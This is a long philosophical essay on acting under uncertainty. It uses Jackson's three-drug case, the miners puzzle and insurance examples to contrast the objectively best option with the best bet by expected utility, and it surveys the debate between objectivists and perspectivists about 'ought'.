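# Acting on a justified judgement that an option is a good bet

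## What makes an option a good bet, and how that differs from being best

People usually have to choose before they know how things will turn out. A doctor prescribes a drug without knowing how the patient will react to it, and a householder decides whether to buy fire insurance without knowing whether there will be a fire. One can judge such a choice by how well it turns out given all the facts, including those nobody knew at the time, or by how sensible it was on the evidence the chooser had. Philosophers and decision theorists distinguish these assessments because they sometimes conflict. The standard example is a medical case that Frank Jackson published in 1991.

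*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes Jackson's case in full. Jill, a doctor, can choose among three drugs to treat her patient John's fairly minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill has no way of telling which is which. Jackson answers that she should prescribe A, and it is hard to imagine a sensible doctor doing anything else.

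If a partial cure is worth 8, a full cure 10 and death −100, then drug A has an expected value of 8. This treats A's partial cure as certain, which slightly simplifies Jackson's version. Drug B has a 50% chance of curing John and a 50% chance of killing him, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. The same calculation gives −45 for drug C.

The comparison doesn't depend much on these particular values. Michael Zimmerman, who uses this case to defend a theory of moral obligation, sets a full cure at 50, a partial cure at 40 and death at −100. Smith (2011) reports in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* that this makes the safe drug worth 40 and each gamble −25. With drug A still worth 8, a full cure worth 10 and even odds, the gamble matches drug A only if the bad drug's result is worth 6, which is too high a value for death.

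Jill also knows that A, the drug she is about to prescribe, is not the best one available. One of B and C would do John more good, but she does not know which.

A second case has the same structure and simpler arithmetic. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live, but if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the miner who is lowest down drowns. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes the example from Derek Parfit, who credited it to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, while leaving both open saves nine for certain.

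Kolodny and MacFarlane think it obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft, and they suggest that most moral theories based on duties or good character would agree, not just those that care only about results. The details of the case can change without changing the verdict. In *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, Muñoz and Spencer use 100 miners, and the choice is between saving 90 for certain and an even chance of saving all 100. *Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2010) replaces the shafts with a demon's three buttons. One of the first two frees ten prisoners and the other frees nobody, while the third is certain to free nine. Choices like these are three-option cases, in which the sensible choice is a safe option that the agent knows is not the best.

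### The terms

The *objectively best option* is the one that would have the best result given all the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest thinking of it as what an omniscient adviser would recommend. It can be a terrible choice for someone who doesn't know those facts. Muñoz and Spencer point out that if a slot machine happens to be about to pay out, playing it is objectively best, even for a gambler who knows only that the odds are poor.

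To assess an option on the evidence, one needs a way of combining what might happen with how likely it is. The usual one is *expected utility*. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, defines it as follows. Suppose an action *a* has several possible results, O₁, O₂ and so on. Each result has a value, V(Oᵢ), and a probability of coming about if the agent does *a*, P(Oᵢ | a). Multiply each value by its probability and add up the products:

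EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | a) × V(Oᵢ)

The sums for the drugs and the miners used this formula. Its name is a little misleading, and Feldman warns against reading it as the amount of good that anyone expects. Nobody who blocks a shaft expects to save five miners, because they will save either ten or none.

To judge whether an option is a good bet, the formula should use the probabilities that the evidence supports, which may differ from the agent's credences. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 for complete disbelief to 1 for certainty. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an author who is fairly confident of living until the next conference talk and less confident that it will go well. A doctor in Jill's position might have a hunch about drug B and be 99% sure that it is the cure. Using that doctor's credences, B is worth 0.99 ×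 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, which beats A's 8. Using the probabilities the evidence supports, B is still worth −45. Zimmerman, in Smith's account, defines the relevant probabilities as the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants. Mason raises the same issue about values, since an agent's actual values may be as unreasonable as this doctor's hunch, and settles on what a reasonable agent, not a perfect one, would believe and value.

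The *best bet* is then the option with the best prospects on the available evidence. Zimmerman uses the phrase for what he thinks people morally ought to choose. According to a review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the best bet is often, but not always, the option with the highest expected value. Under standard decision theory, the best bet always has the highest expected value. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes rivals to expected utility. At least one other rule, which ranks options by their worst possible result, also favors drug A and leaving the shafts open.

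An option is a *good bet* if its prospects, weighted by their probability on the evidence, compare well with those of the alternatives. This is a less demanding standard than being the best bet. Suppose Jill's cupboard also holds a cream that is certain to give John relief worth 7. The cream is a good bet but not the best one, because A is worth 8. Still, a doctor who chose the cream would hardly be reckless. A lotion worth 1 would be better than nothing, but a poor bet when A is available. No formula determines how much worse than the best bet an option can be and still count as good. The answer presumably depends on what would be lost by not choosing the best bet.

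The difference between a good bet and the best one matters because the best one can be very hard to identify. Feldman found that American doctors could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs. Counting different doses and combinations, Jill has millions of options, each with a vast number of possible results. Feldman uses this to object to the idea that expected utility makes morality practical. The objection is strong against a demand that Jill find *the* best bet, but much weaker against the belief that A is a good bet. To justify that belief, she does not need to rank all her options, but she does need some reason to think that she has not overlooked anything far better. Knowing the standard treatments may give her one.

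### Having grounds and using them

A *justified belief* is one held on adequate grounds. Most philosophers allow that such a belief can be false. In a 1912 passage that Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, G. E. Moore held that a strong probability can justify people in saying things that turn out to be false. *Warrant* is the support that entitles someone to hold a belief or to act on it, and it comes in degrees. Ten good trials of drug A give Jill more warrant for believing that it is safe than one trial would. Actions can be warranted too. *Objective and Subjective Oughts* identifies the action that someone's evidence warrants with the perfectly rational one.

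The phrase "held on adequate grounds" covers two conditions, and someone can meet one without the other. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who have followed the same trial with the same care. Both have good evidence that the defendant is guilty and believe that he is, but one believes it because of the evidence and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Philosophers say that both jurors have *propositional* justification, meaning good grounds for the belief, but that only the first has *doxastic* justification, meaning that the belief itself is justified. The usual view, according to *The Epistemic Basing Relation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a justified belief has to rest on a good reason, and that merely having the reason is not enough. Silva challenges this view in *Does Doxastic Justification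 Have a Basing Requirement?*

Turri thinks that a belief based on good evidence can still be unjustified if the believer handles the evidence badly. Another of his jurors reasons from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints to the defendant's guilt, but only because of a tea-leaf reading that these facts make guilt likely. Similarly, a doctor might compare drugs by adding up the values of their possible results and ignoring how probable they are. This gives 10 − 100 = −90 for drug B and 8 for drug A, so the doctor prescribes A, just as Jill does. But the method would still give −90 if B had a 99.9% chance of being the cure, even though B would then have an expected utility of 9.89 and be the better choice. The doctor has good grounds for thinking A a good bet, but reaches that conclusion by a rule that could not justify it.

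Whether an option is a good bet depends on the evidence and the alternatives, but *justifiably believing* that it is one also depends on how the person formed that belief. Someone can take a good bet by luck, or happen to choose the objectively best option even though it was not a good bet. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman describes a doctor who throws a cloth over three drugs and picks one at random. Even if the drug proves to be the best treatment, she has acted unreasonably.

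### Probably best, and still a bad bet

The option most likely to be best may not be a good bet. In the drug case, drugs B and C each have a 50% chance of being best and A has no chance, so a doctor who chose the option most likely to be best would toss a coin between B and C, either of which might kill the patient. This counts against the view that, since nobody can be sure which option is objectively best, the sensible choice is the one most likely to be best. Zimmerman's own first formulation of the view he defends, which he labels extremely rough, is similar. It says that one ought to do what is "probably the best option".

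The trouble does not go away when one option is almost certain to be best. Suppose a householder faces a 1% risk of losing 10,000 in the coming year and can insure against the whole loss for 50. In 99 cases out of 100 nothing happens, and the householder who did not insure is better off by 50. Going uninsured is therefore 99% likely to turn out best. It is also the worse bet. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, twice the premium. (An insurer could not stay in business for long at that price. Real premiums usually exceed the expected loss, and people buy cover anyway because a large loss hurts them more than in proportion to its size. The low premium here lets the point go through on money alone.)

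Kolodny and MacFarlane make the same point with a blind intersection on a country road. It is very likely that no car is coming, and hence that speeding through would be best given all the facts, but they observe that nobody would be justified in concluding that one ought to do it. In Mason's version, a driver reaches a junction late at night while hurrying home to send an email before the London stock exchange opens, which could save many people a lot of money. Mason stipulates that the road is in fact clear, so speeding through is objectively best, not just probably best. It still looks like a bad bet, because the driver could not have known that the road was clear.

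The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, explains the problem. Facts about which option is best in each possible situation give only an *order*. They leave out how much better one option is than another, and a choice under uncertainty depends on that. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that if the hazard at the intersection were a mud puddle instead of a collision, driving on might be fine, although the probabilities and the ranking of the results would be the same. Similarly, if the possible loss in the insurance case were 1,000 instead of 10,000 and nothing else changed, going uninsured would still be 99% likely to be best, but its expected cost would be only 10, so paying 50 to avoid it would be a waste of money.

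So no fixed level of confidence that an option is best makes it the best bet. In the miners case, blocking a shaft becomes the better bet once the rescuers are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it. Jill would need to be more than about 98% sure that B was the cure for it to be a better bet than A. At 90%, B's expected value would still be only −1. The householder should go without insurance only if the chance of escaping the loss is above 99.5%. Each threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with how much the safe option gives up.

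With the original numbers, the options line up like this:

| Case | Option | Chance of being objectively best | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Prescribe A | 0% | 8 |
| Drugs | Prescribe B (or C) | 50% | −45 |
| Miners | Block neither shaft | 0% | 9 saved |
| Miners | Block shaft A (or B) | 50% | 5 saved |
| Insurance | Insure | 1% | −50 |
| Insurance | Go uninsured | 99% | −100 |

In each case the option with the lower chance of being best has the better expected result. A best bet can also be unpleasant. In the insurance rows, the householder's best bet is a certain loss of 50.

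Whether an option is the best bet depends on a body of evidence, unlike whether it is objectively best. If a blood test showed that B was John's cure, B's expected utility would rise from −45 to 10, though neither the drug nor the patient had changed. But what Jill learns later does not change what was a good bet earlier. Andrić (2013) notes in *The Case of the Miners* that if the rescuers leave both shafts open and then find out where the miners were, it still seems that they did the right thing, despite the one death.

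Being probably best and being the best bet are therefore different properties, and evidence that an option has one may not be evidence that it has the other. Jill has excellent grounds for believing that A is a good bet and conclusive grounds for believing that it is not the best drug. Philosophers disagree about which property determines what she ought to do. Objectivists think it depends on all the facts, while perspectivists think it depends on her evidence or knowledge. The more general question behind this dispute is whether a justified belief that an option is a good bet can by itself justify taking it, even for someone who has no justified belief that it is the best option, or who knows that it is not.

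## Whether what one ought to do depends on the facts or on the evidence

In the drug and miners cases, the chooser knows that the sensible option is not the best one. More often, the evidence is misleading. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, describes a doctor who can give a dying patient either treatment A or treatment B. All her evidence indicates that A will cure him and B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Objectivists think she ought to give B, and perspectivists think she ought to give A.

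### Three positions

G. E. Moore defended objectivism in 1912, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave it a well-known example. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) quotes the example. Billy comes home at nine, as always, and flips the switch in his hallway. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbor Alice. Thomson thinks Billy had a moral obligation not to flip the switch. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) gives a qualified defense of objectivism.

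Perspectivists disagree about what makes up the agent's perspective. Frank Jackson says that what an agent ought to do depends on the agent's actual beliefs, while Zimmerman and Kiesewetter say it depends on the available evidence. Kiesewetter objects that on Jackson's view, people could escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it. Errol Lord states his view in terms of reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. He accepts that there can be reasons the agent knows nothing about, but holds that they don't affect what the agent ought to do.

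The division is less sharp than the names suggest. Graham points out that even Zimmerman and Kiesewetter let some facts outside the agent's perspective count, such as which options the agent really has. W. D. Ross held the objective view in *The Right and the Good*, but Zimmerman recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* that Ross changed sides and repudiated it in a later book. Mason credits the change to an argument by H. A. Prichard.

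According to a third view, "ought" has two senses, so there is no real dispute. On this view, the doctor subjectively ought to give A and objectively ought to give B. Andrew Sepielli and Holly Smith hold versions of this view, and Derek Parfit thought that "right" and "wrong" had many senses, all useful.

### The "ought" of deliberation

Objectivists and perspectivists both answer that they disagree about the sense of "ought" that matters most. When the doctor asks herself "What ought I to do?", she wants an answer she can act on. Kiesewetter points out that she can consistently believe that she ought to give A relative to her evidence and B relative to all the facts. But she can't rationally intend both to give A and not to give it. The *deliberative ought* is the one that appears in the conclusion she acts on. Under a principle called *enkrasia*, it is irrational to believe that one ought,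 in this sense, to do something and not intend to do it.

Graham similarly identifies the disputed notion as the wrongness that a morally conscientious person tries to avoid. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, adds that splitting "ought" again would not help. If the doctor knows what she ought to do in each sense and asks what she ought to do all things considered, dividing "all things considered" into two senses only raises the question again.

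This shows that deliberation needs a single answer, but not that the correct answer is the same whoever is judging. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) suggests that it may differ, because "What should I do?" means something like "What should I do relative to the relevant evidence?", and people in different positions count different evidence as relevant. The paper proposes a truce in which a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective but settles what to do by asking what the evidence supports. Someone who thinks "ought" has two senses could accept this, but it gives perspectivists most of what they want, since it makes the evidence-based "ought" the one that ends deliberation.

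### The argument from three-option cases

Misleading evidence is not much of a problem for objectivists. Moore held that people should act on their justified beliefs about what they objectively ought to do, and that these beliefs may be false. The doctor with two treatments will believe that she objectively ought to give A, and will give it. An objectivist and a perspectivist in her position would do the same thing.

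Three-option cases remove this defense, because Jill *knows* that drug A is not what she objectively ought to prescribe. The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. Jill ought to prescribe A.
2. If objectivism is true, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, so it is not true that she ought to prescribe A.
3. Therefore, objectivism is false.

Fred Feldman rejects the first premise, insisting about a similar case that the right thing to do is whatever is in fact best. Mason concludes that the example does not amount to an argument by itself. Kiesewetter supplies one by adding enkrasia:

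1. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do.
2. If Jill is an objectivist, she believes that she ought not to prescribe A, because she can't prescribe the cure without leaving A on the shelf.
3. So if Jill is a rational objectivist, she intends not to prescribe A, and takes a 50% risk of killing John for a 50% chance of curing a skin complaint.
4. A true view of what people ought to do would not lead rational believers to do that.
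5. Therefore, objectivism is not true.

Thomson later softened her view, holding that what one ought to do depends only on facts that some human being knows or could know. Kiesewetter answers that this doesn't help, because Jill would have to reason in exactly the same way if she knew that someone could tell B from C.

Perspectivists have a similar problem. Smith constructed a three-option case against them, and Mason adapts it to Jill. Treatment E will most likely cost the patient a foot. One of treatments F and G will cure him and the other will kill him. This time Jill's evidence settles which is which, but she can't reason well enough to work it out, and she knows this. So she knows that E is not the best bet on her evidence, yet it would be crazy for her to guess between F and G. If three-option cases refute objectivism, this one seems to refute the view that "ought" depends on what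 the evidence supports. Jackson's belief-based version avoids this problem, but only by letting unreasonable beliefs determine what people ought to do.

Mason accepts that the two views are on a par here and defends the evidence-based view on other grounds. Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should not risk John's life to cure a rash. Mason takes this as a sign that morality covers how much risk to take, as well as which results are good. That seems a better reason for perspectivism than the structure of the case alone.

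### Can objectivists recommend the safe drug?

One common reply separates wrongness from blame. Graham thinks that if someone takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom by an innocent mistake, they violate the owner's rights but aren't to blame. In Graham's main example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet, not knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. On this view, flipping the switch is wrong, but Chen would be blameworthy for *not* flipping it, because as far as she can tell, doing so would help Gomez with no downside. Similarly, an objectivist can say that Jill would be blameworthy for gambling on B or C, even if she happened to pick the cure.

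The reply works better for Chen than for Jill. Chen is blameless because she has no idea that she is doing wrong, whereas Jill, if objectivism is true, does wrong knowingly. Objectivists have to explain why doing so is not only excusable but the only thing she could do without blame. Kiesewetter objects that the reply also leaves Jill without guidance, since she wants to know which drug to prescribe and a theory of blame does not answer that question.

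Graham also replies that wrongs differ in seriousness, which fills this gap. As Hurka explains it, a conscientious person can minimize the *expected seriousness* of the wrong she does rather than the chance of acting wrongly. Prescribing A is certain to be wrong but only slightly wrong, while B and C each carry a 50% chance of a terrible wrong.

The numbers from the drug case show how well this works. Suppose the seriousness of a wrong is the amount by which the result falls short of the best that Jill could have achieved. The best is a full cure, worth 10. Drug A is worth 8, so its shortfall is 2. Drug B has a 50% chance of no shortfall and a 50% chance of a shortfall of 110, the distance from 10 down to −100, so its expected shortfall is 55. Drug A wins easily. This is no accident. If the agent's choice does not affect which situation she is in, then for any action *a*:

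expected shortfall of *a* = (expected value of the best available result) − EU(*a*)

The first term on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected utility. When shortfall is measured this way, following Graham's rule always leads to the same action as maximizing expected utility.

The two views disagree about whether Jill, having followed the rule, did what she ought to have done. Graham's reply is hard to reconcile with enkrasia. If Jill *ought*, in the deliberative sense, to minimize expected wrongness, then she ought to prescribe A, and the objectivist has conceded the first premise. If not, a conscientious objectivist in Jill's position believes that she ought not to prescribe A but intends to prescribe it anyway. An objectivist who says this must accept that such a combination can be rational, and so give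 up enkrasia as a general rule.

*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* also questions the goal, arguing that avoiding wrongdoing can't be what a good person ultimately cares about. Suppose someone will soon be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and will probably choose, wrongly, to help only a little. If they lost both ways of helping through no fault of their own, they would do no wrong by doing nothing. Their risk of wrongdoing would fall, but a conscientious person would hardly welcome the change. This objection doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but it suggests that the good at stake is what one should care about. *Is Subjective Moral Truth Explanatorily Prior to Objective Moral Truth?* argues that how someone takes a risk of doing wrong matters even when the probability and seriousness of the wrong are held fixed. If so, a calculation of expected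 wrongness leaves something out.

Davide Fassio rejects the second premise of the simple argument instead. Objectivists say that what Jill ought to do depends on all the facts, and one of those facts is that she can't tell B from C. Fassio thinks that people have objective duties not to be reckless, and whether an act is reckless depends partly on what the agent doesn't know. Given her ignorance, prescribing B or C would be reckless. So objectivism implies that Jill really ought to prescribe A.

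One might object that giving John the drug that is in fact the cure isn't dangerous, since it would cure him in any similar situation. Fassio replies that the type of behavior is dangerous, because doctors who pick at random between a cure and a poison will sooner or later kill someone.

This is the most attractive of the objectivist replies, because it lets Jill act on a true belief about what she ought to do. But the duty not to be reckless has to outweigh the reason to give John the full cure, and objectivism alone doesn't guarantee that it will in every three-option case. Jill also can't weigh the two herself. The duty applies because she doesn't know which drug is the cure, so if she could weigh the reason for prescribing that particular drug, the duty would disappear. Fassio accepts this and compares it to other reasons that exist only while the agent is unaware of them. Kiesewetter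 resists the whole strategy, arguing that it makes little sense to weigh a fact about a drug against a fact about what the doctor knows of that drug.

Even if the strategy succeeds, objectivists need not become perspectivists. Flipping a light switch is not reckless, so the duty gives Chen and Billy no reason to flip theirs, and an objectivist can still say that both acted wrongly.

### The argument from guidance

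Many of these exchanges rest on the idea that morality should be able to guide people. Jackson wrote that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind", and Jill does not know that B is the cure.

Graham asks what it means for a moral theory to guide people. No moral theory can guide a small child who lacks the concepts of right and wrong, so a theory can't be required to guide everyone. Guidance also doesn't always require knowing all the facts. Suppose Lopez can press a button that has a 50% chance of doing some good and otherwise does nothing. If she believes that she ought to produce the most good, she can see that she should press it.

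For harder cases, Graham compares a conscientious person to a selfish one. A selfish person who becomes convinced that only pleasure and pain affect well-being can put that theory's values into decision theory and choose accordingly. The theory has then guided the choice even though it doesn't mention evidence, and a conscientious person could use an objective moral theory in the same way. Critics might object that decision theory is then providing part of the guidance. Graham replies that every theory needs help from logic, and asks why logic is allowed and decision theory isn't.

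Lord's version is more exact. Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, set it out like this:

1. If you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the reasons that make it the case that you ought to.
2. If you are able to do it for those reasons, they fall within your perspective.
3. So if you ought to do something, the reasons that make it so fall within your perspective.

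Way and Whiting think this argument relies on an ambiguity in "able". A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has a general ability to serve but can't serve there and then. If the argument is about general ability, the second premise is false, since one can have the general ability to act on a kind of fact without knowing that there is such a fact. If it is about ability there and then, the first premise needs support.

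Lord supports perspectivism by arguing that people must be able to earn credit for doing what they ought to do. Way and Whiting answer with another doctor. She reasonably but falsely believes that she can give her patient a drug that would save his life, and instead gives him one that only relieves his pain. Relieving his pain is what she ought to do, since she could not have given the first drug. But she deserves no credit for it, because as far as she knew she was letting him die. This seems to defeat Lord's argument, though not perspectivism itself.

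Fox proposes a weaker demand, that a moral theory can *sometimes* guide someone correctly, and argues that objectivism rules out even this. The argument assumes that objectivists about action must also be objectivists about belief. An objectivist could reject this assumption and say that what people ought to believe depends on their evidence. But then Kiesewetter's doctor with two treatments ought to *believe* that she ought to give A and ought not to *intend* to give it, and she could meet both requirements only by being irrational.

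Appealing to guidance is awkward for perspectivists in any case. Mason notes that telling people to do what a reasonable person would do on their evidence does not guide someone who can't work out what that is.

### Advice and hindsight

The best evidence for objectivism comes from advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This sounds true, and Jill would probably say, "You're right, I was wrong to think I ought to give A." But on the evidence she had when the colleague spoke, A was the best bet. Graham makes the same point with the example of someone who has promised to turn on a light at six. All of this person's evidence indicates that it is not yet six. A friend who knows that it is six says that the person is obliged to turn on the light, and the friend seems to be right.

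Perspectivists have explained the adviser's claim in several ways. Zimmerman says that the adviser speaks falsely but is morally obliged to do so. Mason finds that clumsy, and takes "You ought to give C" as short for "The evidence from my point of view supports giving C." Jill would respond by asking what the evidence was, rather than calling the claim false or simply obeying. But the adviser and agent then seem to be answering different questions, so it is hard to see what Jill is taking back when she admits that she was wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by letting the truth of an "ought" claim vary with the information of whoever assesses it.

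Kiesewetter keeps the "ought" tied to the agent's own evidence, but at the time of action. What Jill ought to do at noon depends on the evidence she has at noon, not on what she had while deliberating at eleven. If the colleague tells her at half past eleven, then by noon her evidence will support C, so "You ought to give C" is true when the colleague says it. Whether this is right depends partly on cases where the advice fails to get through. Kiesewetter says that Jill ought to give A if the colleague knows the answer but is out of earshot, or if she has good reason to distrust the colleague. If her distrust is unreasonable, he says she ought to give C, because she is ignoring evidence that she has. These verdicts seem right, and an objectivist can't easily match them.

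This still doesn't explain why Jill should look for evidence. If what she ought to do depends on whatever evidence she ends up with, she could find the answer just as easily without looking. On Kiesewetter's amended view, what she ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she *would* have if she looked for it as she ought to between now and then. The amendment doesn't require her to find everything. If her evidence supports searching the library, and the answer is with a former colleague whom she has no reason to call, what the colleague knows doesn't count. However, Fassio argues in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration* that it is risky to make what an agent ought to do depend on facts she could find out. For example, Jill might have time to read either of two reports but not both, and each alone might support a different drug.

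The amendment still doesn't explain why an adviser who volunteers information is helping Jill answer her question, since she could have answered it correctly without the information. Kiesewetter concedes this and says the adviser is serving something else Jill cares about, John's health.

The evidence from advice also supports objectivism less than it first appears to. Advisers who know more than Jill usually don't know everything. Suppose the colleague is only 90% sure that B is the cure. On the earlier numbers, B is worth −1 and A is still worth 8, so a sensible colleague would advise A, even though B is very probably the objectively best drug. This advice would not fit an "ought" that depended on the facts. Good advice seems to follow the best evidence that anyone in the conversation has.

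Hindsight gives even less support to either side. Graham argues that when people learn more about a choice, they think they are learning what their obligations were all along. Jill might well say afterwards that she should have prescribed B, but Mason observes that she could just as naturally say that she did what she ought to have done in prescribing A. People say the first when they want to do better next time, and the second when they are judging the doctor. Kiesewetter adds that it would be strange if what Jill ought to have done depended on something she learned years later.

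### Knowing part of what one objectively ought to do

Many people who accept that the evidence should guide Jill still feel that the objective "ought" has more authority. On this view, people fall back on the evidence only when they don't know what they objectively ought to do. Muñoz and Spencer argue against this view. In their version of the miners case, all 100 miners are in shaft A, but the rescuer thinks they are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B.

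The puzzle combines three claims that each seem hard to deny:

1. *Upward monotonicity:* If one objectively ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, then one objectively ought to do Y. If you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France.
2. *Positive Link:* If one knows that one objectively ought to do something, then one subjectively ought to do it.
3. The rescuer subjectively ought not to block a shaft.

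The rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B. Either way, upward monotonicity implies that she objectively ought to block a shaft, so she knows this too. By Positive Link, she subjectively ought to block one. But blocking a shaft saves 50 miners on average, and leaving both open saves 90.

Muñoz and Spencer give up Positive Link. "Block a shaft" covers both a very good action and a disastrous one. It follows from "block A", but blocking a shaft may not have the good result of blocking A. The rescuer can certainly block *a* shaft, but she may kill everyone by doing so. For the same reason, an adviser who knew no more than the rescuer would be wrong to tell her to block one.

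But partial knowledge can sometimes guide people. In another of Muñoz and Spencer's cases, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the rescuers don't know which. If they go to the wrong cave first, 50 climbers will die before help arrives. Ten more will die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles. The rescuers know that they objectively ought to bring snowmobiles, and they should bring them. The difference is that snowmobiles save ten more people whichever cave the team tries first: 100 instead of 90, or 50 instead of 40. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the rescuers are guided by knowledge of how good the results would be, and that the objective "ought" adds nothing.

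Muñoz and Spencer also give a counterexample to their own account, on which it is enough to know that snowmobiles improve the result for either cave. Suppose the leader has picked the wrong cave 90% of the time when bringing snowmobiles and only 50% of the time otherwise. Then bringing them saves 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 people on average, and leaving them behind saves 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65. Snowmobiles still improve the result for either cave, but bringing them is the worse bet. Muñoz and Spencer suggest limiting the account to cases where bringing snowmobiles doesn't change how likely the team is to pick each cave.

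Richard Yetter Chappell rejects upward monotonicity instead. He says that whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one she would block. If she would choose the empty one, blocking a shaft would kill everyone, so she objectively ought not to do it. Since she doesn't know which she would choose, she doesn't know that she objectively ought to block a shaft, and the case is not a counterexample to Positive Link.

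A case of Jackson's shows an awkward consequence of Chappell's view. Raising both hands would be wonderful, raising neither would be acceptable, and raising only the left would be a disaster. A malicious person is going to raise only the left. The view implies that this person ought to raise both hands, but that it isn't true that they ought to raise the left one. Some philosophers think this refutes the view. Chappell accepts the result and suspects that the disagreement is largely about words, because in one sense of "ought" we ought to do whatever is entailed by something we ought to do, while in another we ought to do only what is advisable. Either way, the rescuer should leave both shafts open.

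### What a good bet justifies on each view

Suppose Jill justifiably believes that drug A is a good bet. Most objectivists will say that this makes prescribing it reasonable and blameless, but doesn't make it what she ought to do. Fassio's kind of objectivist will say that she ought to prescribe it, because the drugs that might cure John completely would be reckless choices. Someone who thinks that "ought" has two senses will say that she subjectively ought to prescribe A and objectively ought not to, and that there is no further question about what she ought to do.

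Perspectivists say that Jill ought, without qualification, to prescribe A. On Zimmerman's view, this is because A is the best bet on her evidence, not merely a good one. The cream worth 7 is also a good bet, but if morality requires her to do as well as she can for John, she ought not to choose it while A is worth 8. Kiesewetter notes that Zimmerman's framework also allows for moral theories on which all that matters is reaching a certain level of well-being. If relief worth 7 is enough to reach that level, Jill may prescribe either.

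## Whether a justified judgement about what to do can be mistaken

Jill was right to judge that drug A was a good bet, but such a judgement is a belief, and someone can have good grounds for a false belief. Suppose Jill has another patient, who can have an injection or a tablet. The injection is certain to bring relief worth 6. The tablet will either cure the patient, which is worth 10, or cause a severe reaction, which is worth −40. According to the trial data in Jill's file, the risk of a reaction is 20%, so the tablet has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0. On these data, the injection is clearly the better bet.

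Jill has read the file but left the calculation to a colleague who rarely makes mistakes. This time the colleague misplaced a decimal point, used 2% instead of 20%, and got 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−40) = 9. The colleague told Jill only that the tablet is the better bet and that she ought to give it.

Jill has good reason to believe this, but it is less clear that she is justified in acting on it. Perhaps, because of the report, she now ought to give the tablet. Perhaps she still ought to give the injection, because her own data favor it. Or perhaps giving the tablet would be wrong, but she would have an excuse. To choose between these verdicts, we need to know whether a belief about what one ought to do can be both justified and false.

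In *If You Justifiably Believe That You Ought to Φ, You Ought to* (Φ stands for any action), Way and Whiting argue that a justified belief about what one ought to do can't be mistaken. Their thesis covers only beliefs that someone actually holds on good grounds, and only the sense of "ought" that settles deliberation. They don't claim that justified beliefs in general must be true.

Suppose people ought to take the best bet, and Jill knows this. If she justifiably believes that giving the tablet is the best bet, she can justifiably conclude that she ought to give it. Way and Whiting's thesis implies that this conclusion is true, so giving the tablet must really be the best bet. Anyone who accepts the thesis and thinks people ought to take the best bet must therefore say either that the colleague's report somehow made giving the tablet the best bet, or that Jill was not justified in believing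 the report.

### From "I ought to" to a decision

Way and Whiting's main argument starts from enkrasia, the link between believing that one ought to do something and intending to do it. Applied to Jill, the first half runs like this:

1. Jill justifiably believes that she ought to give the tablet.
2. It is correct reasoning to move from "I ought to give the tablet" to deciding to give it.
3. Correct reasoning from justified attitudes leads to a justified attitude.
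4. So there is justification for Jill to decide to give the tablet.
5. So there is justification for her to give it.
6. So she may give it.

Step 3 seems to have exceptions. Someone who has promised to do something can usually reason from the promise to an intention to keep it, but not if they also know that breaking it would let them do something more important. Way and Whiting reply that "I ought to", unlike "I promised to", already reflects all the considerations. If Jill learned something that made it unreasonable to decide to give the tablet, she would no longer be justified in believing that she ought to give it.

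The move from step 4 to step 5 also has apparent exceptions. A billionaire might offer you a reward for *deciding* to go to the cinema, whether or not you go. The reward might justify the decision but not the trip. Way and Whiting answer that the reward would not justify believing that you ought to go either, so the case does not arise for someone who starts at step 1.

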